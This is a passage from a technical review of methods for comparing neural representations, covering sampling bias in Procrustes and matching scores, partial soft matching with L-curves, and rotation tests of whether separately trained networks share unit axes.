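The theory is further along for the Procrustes distance. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, studied what happens when analysts simply compute it from the sample, as most do. The result overstates similarity when the true similarity is low, because a large rotation matrix can fit accidental correlations. They prove an upper limit on the error, relative to population size, that scales roughly as N/√M. They also construct a case in which the error is

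(16B²/3π) √(N/M),

where B is the largest response a unit can give. Halving the error always takes about four times as many stimuli. If the number of units doubles, keeping the error constant takes twice as many stimuli in the constructed case, and the upper limit allows for as many as four times.

None of these theorems covers permutation Procrustes or soft matching, but chance levels are easy to compare for unrelated populations. If the N units in each population are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the same calculation gives a Procrustes similarity of about 0.85√(N/M) for M stimuli. With 1,000 units and 10,000 stimuli, this is about 0.27, compared with 0.03 for semi-matching. With the same number of units, a chance level of 0.1 requires about 72,000 stimuli for Procrustes and about 1,050 for semi-matching. Matching is therefore much less prone to this kind of overfitting, though many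 experiments have fewer than 1,050 stimuli.

Pospisil and colleagues propose a corrected estimator for the Procrustes similarity, with approximate confidence intervals. The analyst can limit the estimator's bias, but this increases its variance. They applied it to recordings from mouse visual cortex, with 2,800 natural images each shown twice, and compared groups of 40 neurons within each animal. With 400 images, the intervals ran almost from 0 to 1. With all the images, the true similarity was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75. These were the neurons with the clearest signals, so similarities published for small recordings without error bars deserve little trust.

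Another test compared two image-recognition networks, using a very large number of images to find the true similarity score. With fewer images, the score's bias depended on how quickly the variance fell off across the principal components. A survey of many networks could therefore find differences in similarity that come from differences in dimensionality.

Recording too few neurons causes a different error. Suppose two animals have the same 10,000 cells, all with uncorrelated tuning, and an experimenter records a random 100 from each. On average, only one recorded cell has its counterpart in the other recording, so the expected matching score is 0.01 even though the full populations match perfectly. Real populations contain many cells with similar tuning, which reduces the problem, but a low score from a small recording is still weak evidence of different tuning. Recomputing the score on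 random subsets of the recorded cells shows whether the score is still rising as more cells are included.

Chun and colleagues derive a correction for the bias in CKA that comes from sampling limited numbers of both stimuli and neurons. It removes the bias from the individual terms of CKA, but a small bias remains in their ratio. The correction doesn't carry over to matching scores because it works on averages over units, and a matching score depends on whether particular units' partners are in the sample.

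### Floors and ceilings

A matching score of 0.3 between a model and a brain area could be close to chance or close to the best possible result, depending on the data.

Shuffling the stimuli in one population gives the floor, which is the score expected by chance. This means reordering the rows of one response matrix, so that the response to a dog lines up with the response to a teapot, and then repeating the whole matching procedure. Shuffling preserves the number of units and the correlations within each population, so it estimates the floor more accurately than the formula for pure noise, which treats all possible partners as independent. A held-out score should fall to about zero after shuffling. If it doesn't, information has probably leaked between the training and test stimuli.

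Some comparisons need a more specific baseline. When Longon and colleagues replaced a network's units with the outputs of a second network trained to separate its features, the new populations were larger and their responses sparser. Either change might affect the score, so they also tested a network with the same architecture as the second but with random weights. Randomly rotating one population gives another baseline, the score the populations would get if they shared only their geometry.

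Ceilings are harder, and matching scores have no standard one. One approach starts from each unit's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the stimulus. If two units have identical underlying tuning and reliabilities aᵢ and bⱼ, their measured correlation is expected to be √(aᵢbⱼ). The plan-weighted average of this quantity,

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ √(aᵢbⱼ),

estimates the score that perfectly matched tuning would reach under the same plan. A unit in a deterministic network has a reliability of 1. Dividing the score by this ceiling corrects for noise, but the result becomes unstable when many units are unreliable.

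Repeated trials allow a more direct check. To test their estimators on neural data with known similarity, Pospisil and colleagues compared the same neurons' responses to the same images on different trials, for a similarity of 1, and different neurons' responses to different images, for a similarity of 0. Both comparisons work for matching scores too. The comparison across trials also tests individual matches, because each unit's correct partner is itself. If the plan often pairs units with the wrong partners there, its individual matches between two animals are not worth interpreting.

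Many neuroscientists use the score between two people, or two animals, as the benchmark for a model. This is a natural comparison, but a model can exceed that score without being more similar to a subject's brain than another subject's brain is, because noise affects both brains' responses but not the model's. A typical NSD voxel would correlate at 0.60 with a noiseless model unit that had the same tuning, but at only 0.36 with an equally noisy voxel that had the same tuning.

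Wu and colleagues compare brain regions only across subjects, because the spatial blurring of fMRI can make two regions of the same brain look more alike than they are. They also drop two measures based on canonical correlation analysis from the brain comparison, because these flexible measures gave inflated values with so many voxels relative to the 1,000 photographs.

### Variability from trial to trial

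Averaging responses over repeated trials reduces noise, but it also discards information about the noise, which is itself a property of the code. Two populations can have the same average responses even though one varies much more from trial to trial, or varies along directions that make two stimuli easier to confuse. A matching score computed from averages cannot detect these differences.

*Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends the Procrustes approach to noisy responses by describing the response to each stimulus as a probability distribution instead of a point. The distance is measured after transforming one population to bring its distributions as close as possible to the other's, averaged over stimuli. If the distributions are normal, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them is the squared distance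 between their means plus a term that compares their covariances. An analyst can weight the two terms differently to find out whether two populations differ in their average responses or in their noise.

Duong and colleagues applied the method to visual cortex recordings from 31 mice. The mice differed about as much in noise covariance as in average responses, and the two kinds of difference were only weakly correlated. The covariance differences were larger for six striped patterns at different orientations, while the differences in average responses were larger for 119 natural scenes.

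Their definition allows permutations as well as rotations, but their applications all use rotations. With permutations, how well the covariance between two units is matched depends on both of their partners, so the objective is no longer a sum over separate pairs, as the simple assignment problem requires. If the noise is independent across units, the objective is still such a sum, because the covariance term reduces to the squared differences between matched units' standard deviations. One can then append each unit's M standard deviations to its M average responses and run ordinary soft matching on the longer tuning curves, which also works for populations of different sizes. This captures how noisy each unit is, but not how the noise is shared among units.

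Other recent methods move further away from unit matching. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, compare noisy responses that unfold over time, with applications to the motor system and to image-generating models. Ye and Wei (2026), in *A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity*, show that several distances between response distributions are special cases of one framework, which borrows a technique from generative models and works well for complicated distributions. For a researcher studying average tuning, a score from trial averages is enough, provided the units' reliability is reported with it.

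### What to report

Readers can interpret a matching score, and compare it with others, if a paper gives:

- the centring and scaling of the responses, and the rule for leaving out any units
- the number of units in each population, and the treatment of positions in convolutional layers
- the number of distinct stimuli (images, not rows) and of repeats
- the type of score, either the average over matched pairs or the correlation with mixtures, and the direction if it matters
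- the score on the training stimuli and on held-out stimuli, with the method of splitting
- the score after shuffling the stimuli, and after a random rotation if the claim is about individual tuning
- for recordings, the reliability of the units and the score between subjects on the same stimuli

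## What can be done when some units have no counterpart?

Ordinary soft matching must assign all of a unit's weight to units in the other population, even if none of them resembles it. This can happen when a voxel contains only noise, or when an artificial unit responds to something the other network doesn't represent.

Forcing units with no counterpart to match lowers the score and can also break up good matches. Suppose x₁ correlates at 0.6 with y₁ and at 0.5 with y₂, while a noise unit correlates at 0.3 with y₁ and at −0.4 with y₂. Matching x₁ with y₁ and the noise unit with y₂ gives a total of 0.2. The swapped pairing gives 0.8, so the optimal plan matches x₁ with y₂, even though x₁ correlates more strongly with y₁.

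Semi-matching allows units in one population to go unmatched, but every unit in the other still needs a partner. Removing unreliable units beforehand helps with noise, but it keeps units that respond reliably to something the other system does not represent.

### Matching part of the weight

Kapoor and colleagues match only a chosen fraction s of the total weight. The row and column totals of the transport plan become upper limits:

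Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ≤ 1/Nx, Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ ≤ 1/Ny, Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ = s.

The partial soft matching distance is the lowest total cost Σᵢⱼ TᵢⱼCᵢⱼ under these limits, without a square root. At s = 1, the allowed plans are the same as in ordinary soft matching. Kapoor and colleagues mainly use cosine distance as the cost, which is 1 − r for centred tuning curves. They get identical results with squared Euclidean distance, as expected for curves of length one, because squared distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance. Without per-unit scaling, squared distance is risky because two weak units lie close together whatever their tuning, so the plan would tend to keep them and drop the strong ones.

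For the toy populations X and Z, setting s = 5/6 reduces the transport cost to zero. The plan leaves out the 1/6 of the weight that previously had to move from x₂ to z₂, which is a copy of x₁.

Kapoor and colleagues describe s as the fraction of units matched, but this is accurate only when the populations are the same size. Suppose 100 units in a population of 120 have counterparts in a population of 190. Each counterpart can receive at most 1/190 of the total mass, so s = 100/190 = 0.53 already covers all the true matches, although 83% of the smaller population has a counterpart.

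Standard solvers need row and column totals that are fixed in advance. Chapel, Alaya and Gasso (2020), in *Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, provide them by adding a dummy unit to each population. Each dummy has weight 1 − s and takes up whatever the other population leaves unmatched. This is the extended plan for X and Z:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Dummy | Total |
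|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Dummy | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 7/6 |

The cost between a real unit and a dummy is always ξ, and the cost from dummy to dummy is 2ξ + A, where A is larger than any cost between real units. If no weight moves between the dummies, all of their weight must move to or from real units, which leaves exactly s to move between real units.

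The solver leaves the dummy-to-dummy route empty because any plan that uses it can be improved. In such a plan, the real units exchange more than s, so some real route from xᵢ to yⱼ carries weight. Taking a little weight off both routes, then sending xᵢ's share to one dummy and supplying yⱼ from the other, lowers the cost by Cᵢⱼ + A per unit of weight. In the plans that leave the dummy-to-dummy route empty, the dummies add a constant 2ξ(1 − s) to the cost, so the value of ξ doesn't affect which plan is optimal. Deleting the dummy row and column gives the partial plan.

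Kapoor and colleagues describe the dummies only as points with a large transport cost, which could mislead anyone writing their own code. If all routes to or from a dummy have the same large cost, including those between dummies, the solver minimizes the total cost by sending the dummies' weight to each other, and the result is ordinary soft matching again.

### Is the score divided by s?

Kapoor and colleagues also define a correlation score, the largest possible value of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼxᵢᵀyⱼ. As written, this sum can't exceed s, because the weights add up to s. They describe the score as the average correlation between matched units, which would require dividing by s and would allow values up to 1. Their simulation results only make sense with this division. One model scores 0.715, but only 62.5% of its weight belongs to units with a counterpart, so its undivided score could hardly have exceeded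 0.625.

The divided score never falls as s decreases. Shrinking all the entries of the best plan for a large s by the same factor gives a valid plan for a smaller s with the same average correlation, and the best plan for the smaller s is at least as good. So a score that improves as an analyst discards more units is not evidence that the discarded units lacked counterparts, because it would improve in pure noise too.

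### Choosing s with an L-curve

Kapoor and colleagues choose s with a rule from the study of ill-posed inverse problems. They compute the matching cost at evenly spaced values of s and plot it against 1 − s. Ideally the curve is L-shaped, with the cost falling steeply as bad matches are removed, then flattening once only good ones remain. They pick the elbow, which is the point with the largest second difference ζᵢ₊₁ − 2ζᵢ + ζᵢ₋₁, where the ζ's are successive costs. For X and Z, the squared-distance cost is zero up to s = 5/6 and then climbs with a slope of 2, so the elbow is at the correct value, s = 5/6.

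An elbow exists only if true matches are clearly better than forced ones. In *Computing All Optimal Partial Transports*, Phatak, Raghvendra and colleagues (2023) prove that the cost is a convex, piecewise linear function of s, whose slope is the added cost per unit of extra weight matched. Let w be the cost of matching all the true counterparts, and suppose every outlier lies at least Cw/ε from anything it could match, for some constant C above 1 and a small ε. The slope then rises from at most w/ε to at least Cw/ε within a distance ε of the true share. The researchers found such a jump near the true share in four real datasets, where the task was to identify the positive examples in a mixed set.

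With enough stimuli, unrelated tuning curves have cosine distances near 1. If the true counterparts all correlate at 0.8 or more, a wide gap separates their distances from those of unrelated pairs, but if their correlations fall gradually from 0.8 to zero, there is no gap and no natural place to stop matching. Voxels from two brains seem more likely to follow the gradual pattern.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the rule picks up numerical noise on a smooth curve, where the curvature is small everywhere. When this happens, the chosen s is usually at one end of the range. They recommend looking at the curve and checking the curvature at the chosen point, or summarising the whole curve by the area under it. The grid spacing also matters, because a curve made of straight segments bends only at its corners. The algorithm of Phatak and colleagues avoids the grid by tracing the entire curve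 in one run, in time roughly proportional to n² times the number of segments.

Little theory supports the L-curve rule, even for inverse problems. *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator* (2019) notes that simplified versions of the rule have convergence proofs under certain conditions, but the original has none.

### Two simulations

To test the method on known matches, Kapoor and colleagues built artificial populations from a set of independent factors. Each signal unit mixed a few factors, and its counterpart in the other population mixed the same factors with different weights. They also added units of pure noise. In one test, populations of 120 and 190 units had 100 matched pairs of signal units. The L-curve rule gave s = 90/190, slightly below the 100/190 needed to cover every true match, and the plan left the noise units unmatched.

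Their other simulation compares how close two models are to a reference population of 100 units. Model A has counterparts for all 100, plus 60 noise units. Model B has 100 units, 80 of which have counterparts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |
| Standard soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |

Partial matching ranks A above B, which Kapoor and colleagues count as correct, while standard soft matching reverses the order. The order reverses because units with counterparts hold 62.5% of A's weight and 80% of B's. Dividing the standard scores by these shares gives 0.54 for A and 0.52 for B, so if the noise units contribute nothing, the signal units match about equally well in both models. Standard soft matching lowers A's score for its 60 extra units, which is a mistake if they are dead recording channels but would be fair if they were working units that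 the reference population lacks.

The partial scores are well above 0.54 and 0.52, so the rule kept only the better signal pairs. If unmatched weight could always be paired at a correlation of about zero, s was at most 0.47 for A (0.339/0.715) and 0.64 for B. Since the score tends to rise as s falls, some of A's lead may come from stricter selection. Comparing the models at the same s, or across the whole range of s, would show whether it does.

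### Ranking units by how well they match

Partial matching can also rank units, because the worst-matched ones drop out first as s decreases. Phatak and colleagues' algorithm makes this ranking consistent, so the units kept at s = 0.5 are also kept at s = 0.6. The algorithm adds weight along chains of re-pairings, which can change a unit's partner but never reduce its matched weight.

Kapoor and colleagues compared this ranking with two others. The first, a brute-force benchmark, deletes each unit in turn and refits the soft matching, permanently removes the unit whose deletion most improves the match, and repeats. The second needs less computation. It fits ordinary soft matching once, uses the plan to predict each unit from the other population, and ranks units by the correlation between prediction and response. They tested all three on two copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition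 network, trained on ImageNet from different random starts. They also tested them on voxels from two NSD participants, in the ventral and dorsal halves of the visual areas V1, V2 and V3.

In both settings, removing the units that partial matching ranked lowest gave almost the same scores as brute force. The correlation ranking did poorly. One likely reason is that it relies on a plan that had to match every unit, so a good unit may not have been matched with its best counterpart.

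Partial matching is much faster than brute force. It takes O(n³ log n) time for each value of s. Kapoor and colleagues give O(n⁴ log n) for brute force, but that covers only one round of deletions. A complete ranking needs about n²/2 fits, which take O(n⁵ log n) time in total.

Partial matching is a good shortcut because its results agree with brute force. But both methods optimise the same correlations, so their agreement can't confirm that the low-ranked units lack counterparts. Confirming that requires evidence from outside the matching, and Kapoor and colleagues provide two kinds.

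As s decreased, the average noise ceiling of the remaining voxels, a measure of their reliability, rose steadily in participants 1 and 2 and again in participants 5 and 7. This is a real finding because the matching doesn't use the noise ceiling, but it is unsurprising because a noisy voxel can't correlate strongly with anything. It doesn't show what happens to reliable voxels that have no counterpart.

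The other is a comparison of maximally exciting images, which are synthetic pictures that drive a unit as strongly as possible. An optimiser repeatedly changes the pixels of a starting image to increase the unit's response, with penalties and small random shifts that keep the picture interpretable. Kapoor and colleagues made such images for pairs of ResNet-18 channels from the top and bottom 10% by matched weight. The well-matched pairs had nearly identical images, and the poorly matched pairs had visibly different ones. This is the stronger evidence, because the matching did not use these images. However, it relies on visual inspection of examples, and each image shows only the peak of a unit's tuning. An analyst can also use the same ranking to repeat the rotation test on the best-matched units alone.

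### Do matched voxels land in the right area?

Matching methods can be tested on voxels whose brain areas are known. Kapoor and colleagues pooled the voxels of two areas in each of two participants and matched the pools across participants. Precision is the fraction of matched voxels whose partner lies in the corresponding area, so random matching would give about 0.5 for areas of equal size. They compared standard and partial soft matching with a much simpler method, which removes every voxel with a noise ceiling below a fixed threshold and then applies standard soft matching. The percentages show the share of voxels each method kept.

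| Areas | Standard | Partial | Noise ceiling ≥ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1v + V1d | 0.839 | **0.905** (76%) | 0.855 (94%) |
| V1v + V2v | 0.677 | 0.680 (99%) | **0.695** (88%) |
| V1v + V2d | 0.880 | 0.884 (99%) | **0.894** (91%) |
| V1v + V3v | 0.798 | **0.853** (97%) | 0.815 (90%) |
| V1v + V3d | 0.882 | 0.890 (98%) | **0.913** (91%) |
| V1d + V2v | 0.881 | **0.971** (71%) | 0.906 (89%) |
| V1d + V2d | 0.706 | 0.708 (99%) | **0.727** (92%) |
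| V1d + V3v | 0.879 | 0.881 (99%) | **0.892** (91%) |
| V1d + V3d | 0.803 | **0.878** (76%) | 0.828 (92%) |
| V2v + V2d | 0.869 | 0.879 (98%) | **0.896** (87%) |
| V2v + V3v | 0.651 | **0.661** (95%) | 0.654 (86%) |
| V2v + V3d | 0.853 | 0.856 (99%) | **0.882** (87%) |
| V2d + V3v | 0.833 | **0.971** (42%) | 0.863 (88%) |
| V2d + V3d | 0.638 | **0.643** (99%) | **0.643** (89%) |
| V3v + V3d | 0.814 | 0.822 (99%) | **0.852** (88%) |

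Partial matching beats standard soft matching in all fifteen pairs. By Kapoor and colleagues' own figures, it beats thresholding in fewer than half of them, although they write that it does so in most. Against a threshold of 0.1, partial matching wins in seven pairs, loses in five and ties in three. The 0.3 threshold is best in eight pairs and partial matching in six, with one tie. Partial matching still has a slightly higher average, at 0.832 against 0.821 (standard soft matching averages 0.800), because a few of its gains are large.

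In all eight pairs where the threshold did better, the L-curve rule had kept 98% or 99% of the voxels. This put s at the end of its range, which is a warning sign, and meant that partial matching barely differed from standard matching. Partial matching gained the most when it dropped many voxels. Precision rose from 0.881 to 0.971 for V1d and V2v, with 71% of the voxels kept, and from 0.833 to 0.971 for V2d and V3v, with 42% kept. A fair comparison would have both methods keep the same number of voxels, since a stricter threshold might also have done better.

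Partial matching improves the hardest comparisons least. The ventral half of each area represents the upper part of the visual field and the dorsal half the lower part, so two ventral halves, or two dorsal halves, respond to the same part of a photograph. The six such pairs have the six lowest standard scores. When the two areas are also neighbours, as with V2d and V3d, partial matching gains at most 0.01, because leaving out poor matches doesn't help much when the wrong area contains good ones.

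### A price for each unmatched unit

A single fraction s sets how much weight stays unmatched, but it doesn't let the analyst specify which units they would rather keep. *Take It or Leave It* (Tripathi, Collard and colleagues, 2026) replaces s with a penalty for leaving each point unmatched, aᵢ on one side and bⱼ on the other. The optimization then determines how much to match. It never pairs two points if the penalty for matching them exceeds aᵢ + bⱼ, since leaving both unmatched would give a lower total penalty.

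With cosine distance and a penalty of 0.35 for each unmatched unit, no pair with a correlation below 0.3 can match. This cut-off has the same meaning for every model, unlike a value of s chosen separately for each model with an L-curve. The penalty could also vary with reliability, so that it is small for leaving out a noisy voxel and large for leaving out a reliable one.

Tripathi and colleagues tested varying penalties on the task of finding positive examples in a mixed set. When the known positives were a biased sample, penalties that reflected the bias raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.85. With a nearly unbiased sample, accuracy rose only from 0.81 to 0.86. Much of the benefit therefore depends on knowing in advance which points to protect. Their other applications are image classification and satellite measurements of ocean waves, so it is still unclear how well the idea works for neural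 populations.

### What partial matching gives up

Partial matching can hide real differences. In the earlier example of a 256-unit layer that contains copies of all 64 units of a smaller one, the divided partial score at s = 0.25 is 1, even though the larger layer has 192 new units. A partial score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of s, and a plot of the score across all values of s is more informative than a single score.

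The partial distance also isn't a metric. Take the earlier example of populations F and G, which have nothing in common, and H, which combines them. At s = 0.5, the partial distances from F to H and from H to G are both 0, but with squared Euclidean cost the distance from F to G is 1, which violates the triangle inequality. F and H are also at distance 0 despite being different populations, which a metric doesn't allow. Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang (2024) point out in *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions* that both faults are general.

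Their alternative uses the unmatched share of the weight as the distance. For a chosen constant k, the distance is the smallest ε for which a plan can leave ε of the weight unmatched and have a root mean square cost (the square root of its total squared-distance cost) of at most kε. The distances between points must first be scaled so that none exceeds 1, which means halving them for tuning curves of length one. With k = 1, H is 0.309 from both F and G, and F and G are 0.5 apart, so the three satisfy the triangle inequality.

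The proof combines two transport plans. If the first leaves out ε₁ of the weight and the second leaves out ε₂, both plans together can still move at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ of the weight, with a transport distance of at most k(ε₁ + ε₂). The new distance is also less sensitive to outliers than the ordinary 2-Wasserstein distance. Moving 1% of the weight to an outlier at distance 1 can raise the 2-Wasserstein distance by 0.1, but it raises the new distance by at most 0.01.

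The analyst still has to choose k. At k = 0 only identical tuning curves count as matches, and for very large k the distance approaches the ordinary 2-Wasserstein distance divided by k. But the same k can be used for a whole collection of networks, whereas the L-curve method gives a new s for every pair. *Scalable Approximation Algorithms for p-Wasserstein Distance and Its Variants* (Lahn, Raghvendra and colleagues, 2025) shows how to approximate the distance to within δ in O(n²/δ³) time, which makes large collections more practical to compare. Kapoor and colleagues suggest metric variants of this kind for clustering, where the triangle inequality matters most. Their simpler version is enough for ranking the units of two populations.

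## Do separately trained networks share the same axes?

Two networks trained from different random starts may learn units with similar tuning, as the convergent basis hypothesis predicts, or they may learn only a similar geometry with arbitrary axes. Li and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities in their AlexNet results because they included no baseline for networks with randomly oriented axes.

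### The rotation test

Khosla and Williams supply the missing baseline by rotating one of the networks:

1. Record the responses of both networks to the same images, as response matrices X and Y.
2. Draw a random rotation matrix Q, with every rotation of X's N units equally likely.
3. Compute the fractional powers Q^α = exp(α log Q) for values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 nothing moves, at α = 1 the rotation is complete, and at α = 0.5 it is the rotation that produces Q when applied twice.
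4. For each α, replace X with XQ^α, fit a new transport plan to Y, and record the soft matching score.

If the two networks share axes, the score falls as α increases from 0. If the axes are arbitrary, X's axes are randomly oriented relative to Y's, so the score should stay roughly constant. Khosla and Williams treat a steady fall as evidence for the convergent basis hypothesis.

As one of two copies of the toy population X rotates through 90 degrees, the score falls from 1 to 0.71 at α = 0.5, then to 0 at the full rotation.

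With more units, a rotation consists of separate turns in many planes (32 of them for 64 units), and taking the power α multiplies each angle by α. The angles of a large random rotation are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. For uncorrelated units of equal variance, the average correlation between a unit and its rotated version is therefore about sin(πα)/(πα):

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
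|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 |

The matching score doesn't fall to zero, because the plan is recomputed to pair the original units with the mixtures that correlate best overall. After a full rotation, the correlations between mixtures and original units have a standard deviation of 1/√N. The best matching then has an average correlation of just under 0.3 for 64 units and about 0.13 for 512. Adding more images doesn't lower this floor, because it comes from the shared geometry, not from sampling noise. A score of 0.25 between two 64-channel layers could therefore come from arbitrary axes alone.

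CKA and the Procrustes distance cannot run this test, because they ignore rotation and their curves are flat whichever hypothesis is true.

### Results from convolutional networks

Khosla and Williams first compared copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. In both an early and a late convolutional layer, the score was clearly higher in the original basis than in a random one, and it fell gradually as the rotation increased.

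They found the same pattern between ResNet20 and VGG16, which have different architectures. This comparison needs soft matching because layers of different architectures often differ in width. The pattern also held between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 object categories instead of 10. This is a modest change of training data, though, because both datasets contain the same kind of tiny photograph.

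Khosla and Williams present these results as curves and give no numerical values for the size of the drop. They conclude that the axes are aligned above chance and describe the networks' bases as similar "though obviously not identical".

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured the effect in larger networks. They trained pairs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on ImageNet, starting the two networks in each pair from different random initializations. For each convolutional layer, they treated channels as units and took each channel's response at the centre of the image. A randomly chosen position gave much the same results. They scored all comparisons with five-fold cross-validation, then applied a full random rotation to one network and fitted the permutation again.

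The table gives the lowest and highest values across layers. The lowest original score and the lowest rotated score may come from different layers.

| Network | Original score | Rotated score | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 9–67% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–64% |
| VGG-16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 18–45% |
| VGG-19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 30–47% |

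The last column converts the drops reported by Kapoor and colleagues into losses relative to the original score. They describe drops of up to 202%, but a score that stays positive can't fall by more than 100%. Their percentages make sense if they divide the difference by the rotated score. A figure of 202% then means that the original score was about three times the rotated one, so rotation reduced it by about two thirds.

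Rotation lowered the score in all four architectures, but by widely varying amounts. One ResNet-50 layer lost 3% of its score, and another lost 64%. Some rotated scores are far above the floor for uncorrelated units, which can happen when a few components dominate a layer's responses. If one component accounts for nearly all the variance and half the units respond to it with the opposite sign, almost every unit and every mixture of units is a copy of that component or its inverse, so units have good matches under any rotation. The rotation test has little power in such a layer, and a small drop is weak evidence that the axes are arbitrary.

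Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 networks trained with Momentum Contrast, which learns from images without category labels. Rotation reduced the average score across layers by 14.87%. If this percentage is also relative to the rotated score, the drop is about 13% of the unrotated score. Networks can therefore share axes without being trained to recognize the same categories.

The permutation scores were highest in the early layers and declined with depth, as Li and colleagues had found in AlexNet. Under soft matching, a layer in one architecture usually matched best with a layer at a similar depth in another. CKA had already shown this pattern in the geometry of representations, and here it also held for the tuning of units.

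### Training time and unfamiliar images

The same study followed networks through their first ten passes over the training images. Most of the agreement between networks appeared during the first pass, long before their accuracy peaked. Comparing each stage of training with a fully trained network gave the same result. Agreement in the earliest convolutional layers changed little with training, because these layers were fairly similar across networks even before training.

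Kapoor and colleagues tracked these changes with the Procrustes score, so their result shows when the geometries converged but not much about the axes. A matching score can't exceed the Procrustes similarity, so the axes could not yet have matched closely where the geometries still differed. The axes may have aligned along with the geometry or later, and a rotation test at each stage would show which.

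Their test on unfamiliar images has the same limitation. They showed ImageNet-trained networks 17 sets of altered images, including stylised and noisy ones. The early layers of two networks remained about as similar as on ordinary photographs, while the later layers diverged. The later layers were more similar on the sets that the networks classified more accurately. A lower Procrustes similarity lowers the upper bound on the matching score, but whether units lose their individual partners on unfamiliar images remains untested.

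### Do the best-matched units share axes?

A layer could have the same average match if all its units match moderately well, or if a few match closely and the rest have arbitrary axes. To distinguish these cases, Kapoor and colleagues, in their 2026 work on partial matching, repeated the rotation test on a pair of ResNet-18 networks at many values of s, the fraction of weight matched.

Rotation lowered the score at every value of s and in every convolutional layer, so the effect holds among the best-matched units as well as in the full population. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the shared axes are not an artefact of pooling many units. They show the drops only as curves.

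This is good evidence that some units have real counterparts, but it doesn't show how many. For example, two layers of 100 uncorrelated units might share ten units, with the other 90 in one layer being a random rotation of the other 90 in the second. At s = 0.1, the plan keeps the ten shared units, and rotation lowers the score from 1 to about a third. At s = 1, rotation still lowers the score, from roughly 0.3 to 0.2. The test therefore detects shared axes at both ends of the range, even though 90% of the units have arbitrary axes.

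A more revealing experiment would remove the best-matched units and rotate the rest. In the example, the remaining 90 units would show no drop. If rotation still caused a clear drop in a real layer after removing the best-matched half of its units, the shared axes would have to extend well beyond a small group of units.

### Transformers and language models

Researchers have hardly used soft matching on transformers, and the clearest rotation test so far found no shared axes. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla trained vision transformers on ImageNet from different random starts and compared the class token, a vector that gathers information from all parts of the image. At every layer, rotation made no statistically detectable difference to the permutation score. The Procrustes score was close to the linear regression score, as in the convolutional networks, so the vectors had similar geometry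 without shared axes.

This result shows that not all trained networks share axes, but it covers only the units of the class token, which each layer updates by addition. Transformers also have hidden units inside each layer, where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. These may behave more like the channels of a convolutional network.

For language models, Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of the small model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random initialization, using sentences from a standard test of semantic similarity. The permutation score was lower than the Procrustes score, which was again nearly as high as the linear regression score. Unlike in the vision networks, agreement did not decline with depth. They report no rotation test for these models, so the permutation score alone doesn't show whether the units share axes. De Varda and colleagues' finding of "partially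 canonical" axes suggests that the answer for language models lies between the two hypotheses.

### Above chance, but how far above?

A fall in the score after rotation is evidence that two networks' axes agree more than expected by chance, but not that most units have a near-identical partner. The results from convolutional networks are solid evidence for the first claim and count against the second.

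Even the highest permutation score in the ImageNet study, 0.80, corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees between two tuning curves, which share 64% of their variance. At the lowest score, 0.20, the angle is 78 degrees and the shared variance is 4%. Kapoor and colleagues describe their permutation scores as a sign of "a strong one-to-one correspondence between individual neurons", which is fair for the best layers but too strong for the worst.

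The Procrustes score provides a natural upper reference point. If two networks shared both their geometry and their axes, the best reordering would align them as well as the best rotation does. In the ImageNet networks, rotation consistently did better than reordering, while linear regression improved only slightly on rotation. Much of the difference between two training runs is therefore a rotation of the axes. One could express the degree of agreement as

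(original − rotated) / (Procrustes − rotated).

The ratio is 0 for arbitrary axes and 1 when reordering works as well as rotation. A layer with an original score of 0.5, a rotated score of 0.3 and a Procrustes score of 0.8 would have a ratio of 0.4. Reporting this ratio for each layer would be more informative than the percentage drop alone, which can be large even when both scores are low.

Rotation can lower the score when no unit has a particular partner, so even the weaker claim needs some care. Suppose every unit in both networks responds to an image's overall contrast, which accounts for 30% of the unit's variance, and the rest of the unit's tuning is unrelated to anything in the other network. Every unit of X then correlates at 0.3 with every unit of Y, so any pairing gives a score of 0.3. After a random rotation, about half of the resulting mixtures of units respond to contrast with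 the opposite sign, and the score falls to about zero. Using only rotations that leave the population's average response unchanged avoids this problem and would keep the score in this example at 0.3. A shared response of this kind can't fully explain the ResNet-18 result, because the best-matched channels there have nearly identical maximally exciting images.

As Li and colleagues suspected, a low matching score can also mean that two networks divide the same features differently among their units. Longon and colleagues calculate how much the score drops when units mix several features. If one network has a unit for each feature and the other mixes n features equally in every unit, a single-feature unit and a mixed unit containing that feature have a correlation of 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If one network combines features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other combines 2 with 3 and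 4 with 5, matched units share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5.

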